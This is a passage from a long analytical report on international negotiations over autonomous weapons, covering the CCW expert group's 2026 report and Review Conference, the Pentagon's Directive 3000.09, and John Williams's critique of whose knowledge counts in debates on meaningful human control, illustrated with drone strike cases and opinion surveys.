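The life-cycle view also works in both cases if one person has to bring the information together, but it needs a separate standard for how much that person must know. Both weapons need certification, but it is nearly sufficient only for the ship's gun, whose targets are few and distinctive. Even the gun's crew must know which aircraft are nearby, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. Advance directives could work for the munition if it always ended the attack when it lost contact or met unfamiliar conditions. Commander's intent, as Hepworth and colleagues present it, fails in the second case because their vehicle gains freedom to act just when its commander stops receiving information.

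## What have governments agreed about control and information?

By the end of November 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding rules about what users of autonomous weapons must know. In September, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report that includes a requirement about understanding these weapons, but only as one element of a possible future agreement. In November, the CCW's members gave the group two more years to draft that agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The duties of commanders and operators therefore still come from international humanitarian law and national policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

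### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW consists of a general treaty and five protocols, each about a kind of weapon or its remnants. In 1995, governments adopted a protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. Each protocol binds only the countries that accept it, so even if governments agree on one for autonomous weapons, it might not bind some of the countries that build them.

The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Military powers have less reason to stay away from talks in which nobody can outvote them, and rules are more useful if those powers accept them. But requiring consensus also lets them remove any provision they dislike.

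In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an "instrument". They left open what kind of document this would be, such as a treaty or a declaration of intent. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describes its work in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. From 2024 it discussed a "rolling text", which the chair revised as governments' positions changed.

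### Which weapons the September report covers

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator and in a way that causes loss of life. On September 4, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair put several interpretations of this paragraph on record, including that it applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what they were designed for. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The report therefore appears to cover a munition designed to destroy radars if it could also kill the people beside them.

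The chair also distinguished between a class of targets and a "specific group of targets". A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. This is a good answer to the claim that the Molniya's operators had chosen its target by choosing a petrol station, because its software was meant to look for a class of object.

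In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds the paragraph less clear about where a weapon system ends. He notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That wording would have excluded a military weather station from a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the station's data. The final report requires only that the components operate together. The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, different sensors may find the target in different attacks, so it may not be possible to list the components in advance.

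If Sari is right, governments may have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon but might supply information to one. That would be a burden but could also be useful. For example, a review of the missile alone would not have found the outdated database record that reportedly put the school in Minab on a target list.

### What users must know, from December to September

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also set out measures that would give users some of the knowledge they need. Under these, governments should:

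- make sure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use
- ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and expected effects, by testing it in realistic simulations and training commanders and operators
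- provide "understandable human-machine interfaces"
- reduce automation bias as much as possible

A government that used a munition with unforeseeable effects would break a prohibition, but one that gave its operators a confusing screen would only be ignoring a recommendation. In its March 2026 statement, *Box IV*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked governments to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures on testing and training, so that those measures could become legal requirements too.

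The December text did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, listed the absence of the first three among the concerns remaining in January. The draft report that the chair circulated on July 7 included all four. In August, the ICRC told negotiators that they had to keep paragraph 39(c), which required these qualities in the weapon's operation and functioning. It also wanted to keep a requirement for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. Radar classifiers lost accuracy when researchers moved them from open ground to woodland, which is a good argument for the word "variable".

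Some governments objected that the four terms were not part of IHL and had no agreed meaning. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September 3 session, shows that the chair tried to satisfy them by keeping the terms but adding an explanation of what each required in this context. He also said that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the revised draft of the same paragraph instead asked governments to ensure that people could understand the weapon.

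Many delegations were ready to accept this version, which still contained the four terms. Canada and France could accept the text, South Korea thought the group had achieved its goal, and Singapore was positive but wanted to check the text's technical, operational and legal accuracy. Britain praised its balance. Switzerland called the text the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions. Russia wanted more changes. The United States thought the draft was a strong enough basis for further talks, but wanted it to state existing law accurately and to separate that law from everything else.

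The group adopted its report the following night, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock" so that the session would still formally end on September 4. The adopted version no longer contained the four terms. Human Rights Watch reported that it also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from international law to IHL. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but did not specify who had asked for which deletion. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

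| | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon | Governments should ensure that people understand it | Governments should ensure that people understand it | Governments should ensure that people can understand it |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required | Removed |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

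The chair told the preparatory meeting that the risk-reduction measures were still based on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is compatible with Human Rights Watch's account, because the report kept that general aim but removed four of the qualities that would help people achieve it.

The change to "can" is reasonable up to a point, since no government can guarantee that every officer has absorbed a manual. An official who removed the warning about weather radars would still violate the requirement, because nobody could then learn about the fault. The requirement would be less effective against a commander who had the full manual but never opened it. The December text addressed that problem separately by asking governments to train people in the weapon's limitations, so much depends on whether a future agreement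 contains a strong rule on training.

Explainability is probably the smallest loss for commanders among the four deleted terms, since current methods cannot reliably provide it. Predictability and reliability matter more because tests are supposed to establish them. IHL does not fully replace these two terms. The ICRC holds that IHL already requires users to anticipate a weapon's effects, but governments that disagree about how accurate the prediction must be can no longer look to paragraph 39(c) for guidance. Traceability would mostly have helped investigators.

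### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

By the last day of the September session, the phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgement". (The UN's automatic transcript of the chair's later speech has "controlling human judgment", presumably a transcription error.) "Human" can describe both nouns in the old order but only "judgement" in the new one, so governments could disagree about who or what exercises the control. A government could say that a geographical limit built into the software counts as control, as long as a person judged beforehand that the attack would be lawful.

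Governments had disagreed for some time about when humans must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked them in 2025 whether international humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect and come before the weapon begins to select targets. For example, setting a munition's search area and time limit before launch would be indirect control.

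The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role out of the formal session on September 3 and into an informal meeting that evening, where delegations could treat them as a package. The formal exchanges therefore show more of the result than of the bargaining. The most likely explanation for the new order is that it gave each side something. Governments that wanted the word "control" kept it, and those that feared a duty to supervise every strike got a phrase that does not clearly impose one.

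Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, formally stated the narrower reading on September 4. It understood the report's references to control and human judgement as creating no legal standard beyond IHL and as not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, the report also did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. Türkiye also declared that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

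Human Rights Watch read the same report more generously, as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Both readings fit the new phrase, which is probably why governments could agree on it. But they lead to different conclusions about a munition that searches for hours without a radio link. On Türkiye's reading, setting its parameters carefully may be enough, while someone who thinks the control itself must be human can object that nobody controls the munition once it is in the air.

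The phrase "meaningful human control" was already absent from the December text. On September 1 the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation, held an event for delegates on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC still uses the phrase. Omitting it from the text avoided the argument about its vagueness, but "context-appropriate" and "control and human judgement" also leave open how much control is enough.

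### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States preferred the word "judgment" before Article 36 published *Killer Robots*. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the American government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judging how, when, where and why to use force is different from controlling a weapon by hand. On this view, a commander can exercise enough judgment over a munition that nobody can recall.

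The directive does not define "appropriate", but it is fairly specific about what people need to know. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the weapon's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or prompt its users for further instructions. Commanders and operators must have the training and doctrine to understand what its autonomy can and cannot do.

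Senior Pentagon officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The policy chief and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. In the first review, they check whether the design allows appropriate human judgement and whether there is a plan for realistic tests. In the second, they check the test results, the training and the legal review. If the software changes after fielding, for example through machine learning, testers have to examine the weapon again.

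Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. A Phalanx gun or a drone that locks on to a vehicle its operator has picked would therefore be exempt, but a munition that searches for its own targets without supervision would need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, though lawyers must still examine the weapon.

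The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It covers interfaces and testing in more detail than the GGE's December text, and it makes specific officials responsible for checking. But it is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other government. Outsiders also rarely learn what a review found, so they cannot easily tell how much knowledge officials consider "appropriate" for a particular weapon.

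In February 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic, the AI supplier that makes Claude, over this kind of discretion. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court in March.

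OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It is hard to tell when this clause would apply, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement rather than "human control".

A supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, so the customer has good reason to listen when the supplier says the model is unsuitable for a weapon. The Pentagon argues that elected governments and their officers, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself, but officials can decide well only if the supplier tells them about the failures.

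### Russia and China

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought these weapons could considerably reduce the harm war does. It described human control as important for obeying the law, but wanted to leave "specific forms and methods of such control" to each government. Russia had argued in a 2024 working paper, cited by JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests.

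Russia's position gives other governments little basis for criticising a particular weapon. If each country decides what counts as control, Russia could say it exercised control by sending a drone without an antenna to a petrol station. Other governments could still argue that the attack broke IHL, but Russia holds most of the evidence.

China was brief at the same meeting. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Its own proposal is older. In a 2022 working paper, it distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the latter:

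- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point during the task.
- Nobody can stop them after they start.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, as the paper seems to require, China would ban very little. The Molniya was lethal and nobody could stop it, but it searched for a particular kind of object, and there is no evidence that it learned in flight. The second, third and fifth characteristics relate to what people know and can act on. A ban on weapons with any one of those three would be much stricter and would cover a munition without a radio link.

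### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the group's report. Before the meeting, 50 governments, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, had called for a mandate to negotiate. A group led by Ireland proposed 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States largely wanted each government to impose its own controls in line with IHL.

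Magnus Løvold described how the mandate shrank during the week. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this sequence:

1. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen governments wanted it within a year.
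2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
4. Overnight, the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
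5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Guardian's report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, stresses Russia's objections, while JURIST and Løvold blame both Russia and the United States.

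Under the mandate the conference adopted, the group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Delegates can draft text that would work as a treaty, but no government has promised to accept one, and any government can still refuse at the end.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni is partly right, because the group's earlier mandate was only to formulate elements and it now has one to produce a complete document. But the September report recommended those elements "without prejudice" to future discussions, so governments can reopen all of them. By 2028 the text could regain predictability and reliability and lose the requirement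 that people can understand these weapons.

Most parties to the CCW support negotiating a treaty, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour, including 70 CCW parties, about 55% of the total. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98, though its figure includes countries that were only open to a binding agreement.

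The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country could block a decision there to begin negotiations. In 2025, 156 countries voted in its disarmament committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The text that the Assembly adopted urged the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation". Løvold thinks that governments that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. In 1997, governments went outside the CCW to agree a treaty on anti-personnel mines, which bound many countries but not Russia, China or the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a clear standard for what users must know, but the countries that have done most to develop these weapons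 would probably not join.

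## Whose knowledge counts in the debate about control?

The governments in Geneva disagree about how much users of autonomous weapons must know, but nearly all of them argue in terms of military needs and international humanitarian law. In *Locating LAWS* (2021), John Williams, an international relations scholar at Durham University, argues that these terms leave out the people most likely to live beneath the weapons. He calls the range of knowledge, assumptions and speakers that a debate treats as valid its "epistemic space", and he thinks this space is very narrow in the debate about meaningful human control.

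Epistemic space is different from the information an operator has. An operator with perfect sensors could still hold every assumption that Williams criticises, and a more inclusive debate would not by itself give the operator more information. The two are connected through the target profile, because someone has to decide what a fighter looks like before a sensor can search for one.

### Williams's argument

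Williams reviews three bodies of writing on autonomous weapons and thinks they all put the same kind of person in control. Writers on security worry mainly about arms races and crises that escalate too quickly, and draw their lessons from the Cold War. They therefore want a skilled strategist who calmly weighs costs and benefits. Williams objects that the Cold War is a poor guide to how Western countries have used force over the past 250 years, including in colonial conquest, slavery and the destruction of indigenous peoples. Since 2001, American strategy documents have described poorly governed regions as threats, and drones have become a main means of attacking people there. Williams found that these writers showed no interest in what the inhabitants think control should involve.

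Lawyers and ethicists start from an individual who has rights and can answer for their actions. They compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who obeys the law, and look for a specific person to hold accountable. Williams points out that the countries most likely to use the weapons also write, administer and enforce that law. Participants in the mainstream debate do not ask whether people in the places attacked would regard the outcome as justice. In the literature he surveyed, only Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, deliberately drew on a non-Western idea. He used ubuntu, a southern African idea that people are human through their relationships with others, but only to support a legal right to dignity.

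Williams's main example from engineering is Missy Cummings, who cites her experience as a fighter pilot and robotics professor and complains of debates full of "emotional rhetoric". He thinks such arguments make detached calculation the test of who deserves to be heard, even though machines can pass that test more easily than people. He also objects to comparisons between autonomous weapons and self-driving cars because he thinks they make violence seem ordinary.

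Williams concludes that the "meaningful human" in this debate is close to a caricature of a rational, white, Western man. Judging whether control is meaningful requires knowing its purpose, which Williams thinks depends on what one takes a human life to be. "Who is a meaningful human?" therefore comes logically before "what is meaningful control?" An anonymous reviewer of his article, who had long taken part in the CCW talks, replied that the talks assume nothing in particular about humanity. Williams treats this reply as a symptom of the problem, since several major philosophical traditions deny that a neutral account of being human is possible.

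He borrows the "abyssal line" from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos to explain how the exclusion works. People on one side of this line can take part in the argument, even if they lose it. What people on the other side know does not count as knowledge, so they never enter the argument. For example, a general who wants more drone patrols may lose to a lawyer. A villager who knows how the patrols have changed daily life may appear in the lawyer's evidence as a victim, but nobody asks the villager how much control is enough.

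Williams's claim concerns the kinds of knowledge that shape the debate. He distinguishes it from a charge of neocolonialism, on which he takes no position. That charge would concern outcomes, such as former imperial powers using the weapons, or the rules about them, to dominate their former colonies. A treaty could treat poor countries fairly and still rest on a single account of what a person is.

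His research agenda has four parts:

1. a fuller and more honest history of the West's wars against the rest of the world, and of how academic disciplines took part in colonialism
2. research with the communities most likely to face autonomous weapons, in which their members lead and outside experts follow
3. the use of non-Western philosophy to question ideas about what a person is and what makes someone accountable
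4. a challenge to myths of Western technological superiority

He develops only the third part, and briefly. He writes that in Daoist, Confucian, Andean and some Indian thought, people exist through their relationships with others, and in some traditions with nature and the dead. He does not want to discard existing work on control or hand control to somebody else.

Williams's claim that the question of what a human is comes logically before the question of control is weaker than the rest of his argument. Everyone who writes about control assumes something about human beings, but people who disagree about what gives a life value can still agree that nobody should bomb a school. Williams also uses "meaningful human" both for someone fit to exercise control and for someone whose experience matters. These can be different people. The pupils killed in Minab mattered fully under the law, but they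 were not qualified to design a targeting system. His complaint that people under attack have no say in what counts as adequate control is more persuasive, and it does not depend on first settling what a human is.

### Who decides what a fighter looks like?

American drone strikes show how an attacker's assumptions can become a target profile even when people operate the weapons. In "signature strikes", the United States attacked unidentified people because their behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. The New York Times, citing several officials, reported in 2012 that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2016, the government denied doing this automatically.

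On February 21, 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for several hours. The Los Angeles Times later obtained a transcript of the crew's conversation. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban, adding "that's what they do." Helicopters then attacked the convoy, which was carrying civilians. The American count was 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23, including two small boys.

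The crew could see clearly enough to tell that people were praying, but they misunderstood what prayer meant, and a better camera would not have corrected that. Almost any Afghan could have told them that fighters and shopkeepers both pray. An American investigation blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting, so the failure was partly ordinary professional error as well as ignorance of Afghan life.

Something similar may have happened on March 17, 2011, when a drone strike at Datta Khel in Pakistan killed about 40 people. Survivors said most of the dead were elders and other civilians at a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. An unnamed American official said all the dead had acted in a manner consistent with militants linked to al-Qaeda. Armed men meeting in the open could match both descriptions, and by several accounts a few militants did attend.

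An autonomous weapon that targeted people would apply such assumptions, fixed in advance, everywhere it flew. Even if its sensor recognised armed men perfectly, its accuracy in identifying fighters would depend on how many other men carried rifles by local custom. In a hypothetical district where 1,000 men carry rifles and 50 of them are fighters, only 5% of the men it identified would be fighters. In a district where 60 men carry rifles, including 50 fighters, the figure would be 83%.

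Tests may not reveal this fault. If the same analysts label the images for both training and testing, and mistake armed farmers for fighters, software that repeats their mistake will score highly. In the earlier weather radar example, a sensor confused two objects. Here the sensor would work as designed, and the error would lie in what the developers set it to find.

### What people who live under drones have said

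In *Living Under Drones* (2012), law clinics at Stanford and New York University reported interviews with people from North Waziristan, the Pakistani district that includes Datta Khel. Residents described drones circling overhead day and night. Some had stopped attending jirgas and funerals because they feared that any gathering might look like a target, and some kept their children home from school. In 2013, 13-year-old Zubair Rehman told members of the US Congress how a drone had killed his grandmother while she worked in a field. He said "I no longer love blue skies", explaining that drones did not fly in bad weather.

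Earlier that year Farea al-Muslimi, a young Yemeni writer, told a US Senate subcommittee about a strike on his home village, Wessab. He said many villagers knew the man the Americans had killed, and that local officials could easily have arrested him. If so, the villagers knew something that bore directly on whether the attack was necessary, and no sensor on the drone could have supplied it.

Testimony of this kind can also reveal harms that the usual calculation misses. The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I refers to civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. It does not clearly cover the loss of a village's assemblies, although that loss may last for years and make disputes harder to settle. People who debate control one strike at a time will tend to overlook this harm, because it comes from the constant possibility of a strike.

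But people who live under drones do not all agree. The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed people from North Waziristan and found that most supported the strikes, often because they feared the militants more. Neither he nor *Living Under Drones* used a random sample, and a Pakistani legal charity that opposed the strikes helped find many of the report's interviewees. Williams himself cites Shah in warning of methodological failings in research on life under drones in Pakistan. He also objects to researchers who give these experiences meaning only by translating them into legal claims.

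In 2021 Williams expected the people facing these weapons to be the non-white inhabitants of some of the world's poorest and least secure places, but that description has turned out to be too narrow. The best-documented deaths so far occurred in Zaporizhzhia, a large industrial city in Europe, in a country that is developing similar weapons. Newspapers named the three people who died there, and Ukrainian experts took the drone apart, whereas the UN panel on Libya identified nobody killed by an autonomous Kargu-2. The difference may have more to do with Ukraine's working government and the world's attention to its war than with any theory of knowledge, but it still has the effect Williams describes.

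### Do governments of the global South speak for the people left out?

Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have led the calls for a treaty, which seems to contradict Williams. Bode (2019), in *Norm-making and the Global South*, found that 39 of the 74 countries that had formally contributed to the CCW's meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014 were from the global South. The number of contributors that supported a ban rose from five in 2014 to 18 in 2018, and all but Austria and the Holy See were from the global South. Bode argues that these countries were making international norms instead of merely receiving them. Pakistan was the first of them to speak on the subject, partly because of the drone strikes on its territory.

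Williams knows that these governments are active but thinks they argue in the same terms. Brazil, Sri Lanka, South Africa and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, all appealed to international humanitarian law. One could reply that their diplomats used legal arguments because they found them convincing. Assuming they were just repeating Western arguments would be condescending and would dismiss the people Williams wants others to hear. The African Group's 2018 statement also went beyond technical law, calling it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies.

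Research on the negotiations gives Williams some support. For *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) interviewed ten diplomats from small states in the global South, each their country's only disarmament diplomat in Geneva. A delegate from a weapons-producing country asked one of them which paragraph of the report they were responsible for. Larger delegations divided the report among several lawyers and engineers, but this diplomat had to read all of it. Some small states also kept quiet about autonomous weapons in exchange for support on trade or development. Others became influential by mastering the technical arguments, though this meant arguing in the experts' terms. One interviewee said American officials took the Palestinian delegation, a single woman, very seriously because of the quality of her reasoning.

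In an interview for *Non Western Thought in Negotiations on Killer Robots*, published in 2023 by the Pakistani legal institute RSIL, Bhila said that only 17 of Africa's 54 countries had contributed to the expert group since 2017. He also described how Latin American and Caribbean countries tried to include concerns about race, ethnicity, gender and age in the group's 2023 report. A first draft mentioned ethnicity and gender but not race, and the final version, which delegates finished long after working hours, dropped all these concerns. Bhila suspects that heavily armed countries prolong meetings deliberately because small delegations cannot send in a second shift. He offers no direct evidence that the delays are deliberate, but late sessions would put small delegations at a disadvantage either way.

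Even a government with enough diplomats may not speak for the people living under drones. In 2013 The Washington Post reported, citing secret documents, that senior Pakistani officials had privately endorsed the strikes they condemned in public. Governments in the "global South" also disagree with one another. VCDNP's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, which summarises an article by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, reports that small states tend to want a strict treaty, while China and India are acquiring AI-enabled military systems of their own. Medium-sized countries that face armed violence at home or nearby tend to be less supportive of strict rules, so experience of war can make a government want these weapons.

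Williams's theory is hard to refute. If officials from the global South cite IHL, he can say that the forum shaped their language, and if villagers cite it, he can blame the interviewers. A fairer test, which the theory could fail, would let people in affected areas choose the questions, speak their own languages and discuss alternatives before anyone mentioned the law. If they then asked for much the same things as Article 36 or the ICRC, such as adequate information, limits on use and someone to hold accountable, his claim that the present debate excludes a distinct kind of knowledge would be much weaker. Williams accepts the principle behind such a test, since he says that nobody can work out these people's views from theory.

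### Does international humanitarian law already include everyone?

Every UN member has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Many newly independent countries also took part in drafting Additional Protocol I between 1974 and 1977, and liberation movements attended the conference. They secured a clause that treats wars against colonial domination, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international armed conflicts. The United States and Israel never became parties to the Protocol. It is therefore misleading to say the West simply imposed the modern law on everybody else.

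Williams stresses that European lawyers once used a "standard of civilisation" to decide which peoples deserved legal protection. He argues that today's legal idea of the individual as a holder of rights comes from that tradition. But an idea can be useful to people whom its inventors excluded, and anti-colonial movements themselves demanded equal rights and self-determination.

The law also settles some of the cases. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and praying or attending a jirga does not remove that protection. One can criticise the attack in Uruzgan without a new theory of knowledge, because the crew only needed to know that praying is weak evidence that someone is a combatant.

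IHL is less helpful in deciding what should raise a doubt. The camera operator in Uruzgan was confident because he misread what he saw. Applying a universal rule still depends on particular people to judge which behaviour is suspicious, how many died and whether the attacker was reasonable. The courts' "reasonably well-informed person" may know a lot about radar but very little about village assemblies. Universal ratification means that governments accepted the law, but not that people in Waziristan had any part in applying it.

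### Later research on public opinion and "the human"

Williams complains that researchers who want to know what "people" think of autonomous weapons mostly ask Americans. For *From the Reel to the Real*, Bode and Mohan (2025) surveyed 510 people in India online in January 2023. They asked about four kinds of story common in English-language fiction, including one in which AI gives its makers powerful weapons and another in which it rebels against them. Only 5% of respondents said none of these stories had influenced them. Many also named Indian films such as *Robot*, in which a scientist builds an android for the army and a rival makes it murderous.

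A few respondents mentioned the *Mahabharata*, an ancient Indian epic. Bode and Mohan think they probably had in mind weapons such as the god Krishna's discus, which finds its target by itself and returns to him. Its power comes from Krishna, who commands it as an extension of himself. This relationship is closer to the relational thinking Williams recommends than to the usual picture of a machine that has escaped its owner's control. This way of thinking does not obviously favour stricter control, though. In two Ipsos surveys that Bode and Mohan cite, India was the only country where at least half of respondents supported autonomous weapons (50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020).

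Their own survey was in English, so it mostly reached educated people who may know Western films well. When asked to explain how popular culture had affected their views on regulation, half of the respondents said they did not know. The results show that Indian and Western ideas mix, but reveal little about what people in India's conflict zones think.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026) reports a much larger survey. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but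 its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. People who thought AI benefits society were much more supportive, and those more willing to use military force were somewhat more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with overall support for the six uses, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system.

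Chinese and Taiwanese respondents also put the fully autonomous system last, which counts against a simple division between a West that values human control and a non-West that does not. Williams does not propose such a division, but he thinks people may understand control itself differently, which is hard to detect with a fixed questionnaire. The researchers wrote theirs in German and had it translated. The questions also put respondents on the side that uses the weapon, as the word "enemy" shows. None of the six was about how much control people would want over an armed drone above their own street.

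Jungherr and colleagues say that their survey does not represent world opinion. It left out Ukraine and other active war zones, as well as India, Israel, Russia and Turkey. It also included no country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Some respondents in Taiwan or Finland may one day face these weapons, but the survey did not reach the communities that Williams had in mind.

Kevin Jon Heller also questions "the human", but for a different reason. In a 2023 article, he argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Schwarz and Renic's *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) criticised the article, and Heller answered them and other critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Heller and Williams both reject an idealised human, but Heller's argument makes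 machines compare more favourably with people, while Williams's casts doubt on the choice of human judges. Suchman's *l/legal War* (2025) extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance. On that approach, one could ask whether the public controls the decision to fight, as well as whether an operator controls a strike.

### What would change in a rule or a weapon?

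Williams drafts no rules, but his second proposal, research with affected communities, has fairly clear practical uses. Before an armed force approved a target profile that described people, reviewers from the region could say which civilians would match it. They could also label some of the test images independently of the developers. Where the labels differed, the developers would learn of a problem that they could not see from their own accuracy figure. A treaty could require such a review, although the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would make it unnecessary for most such profiles.

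Local knowledge could help even with a munition that attacks only radars. The earlier example assumed that civilians arrived at a radar site at a steady rate, but residents might know that the road beside it is empty most days and crowded on market day. In that case, a reconnaissance flight on the wrong morning would badly mislead the commander. The residents' knowledge would improve the operator's information in the ordinary sense, without any change in philosophy.

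Armed forces would struggle to collect such knowledge in wartime. They can hardly consult villagers behind enemy lines, and informants may denounce personal rivals or risk death for talking. Some people would also refuse to help improve a weapon meant for use in their own district. Under Williams's approach, researchers would have to treat that refusal as an answer about acceptable control rather than as missing data.

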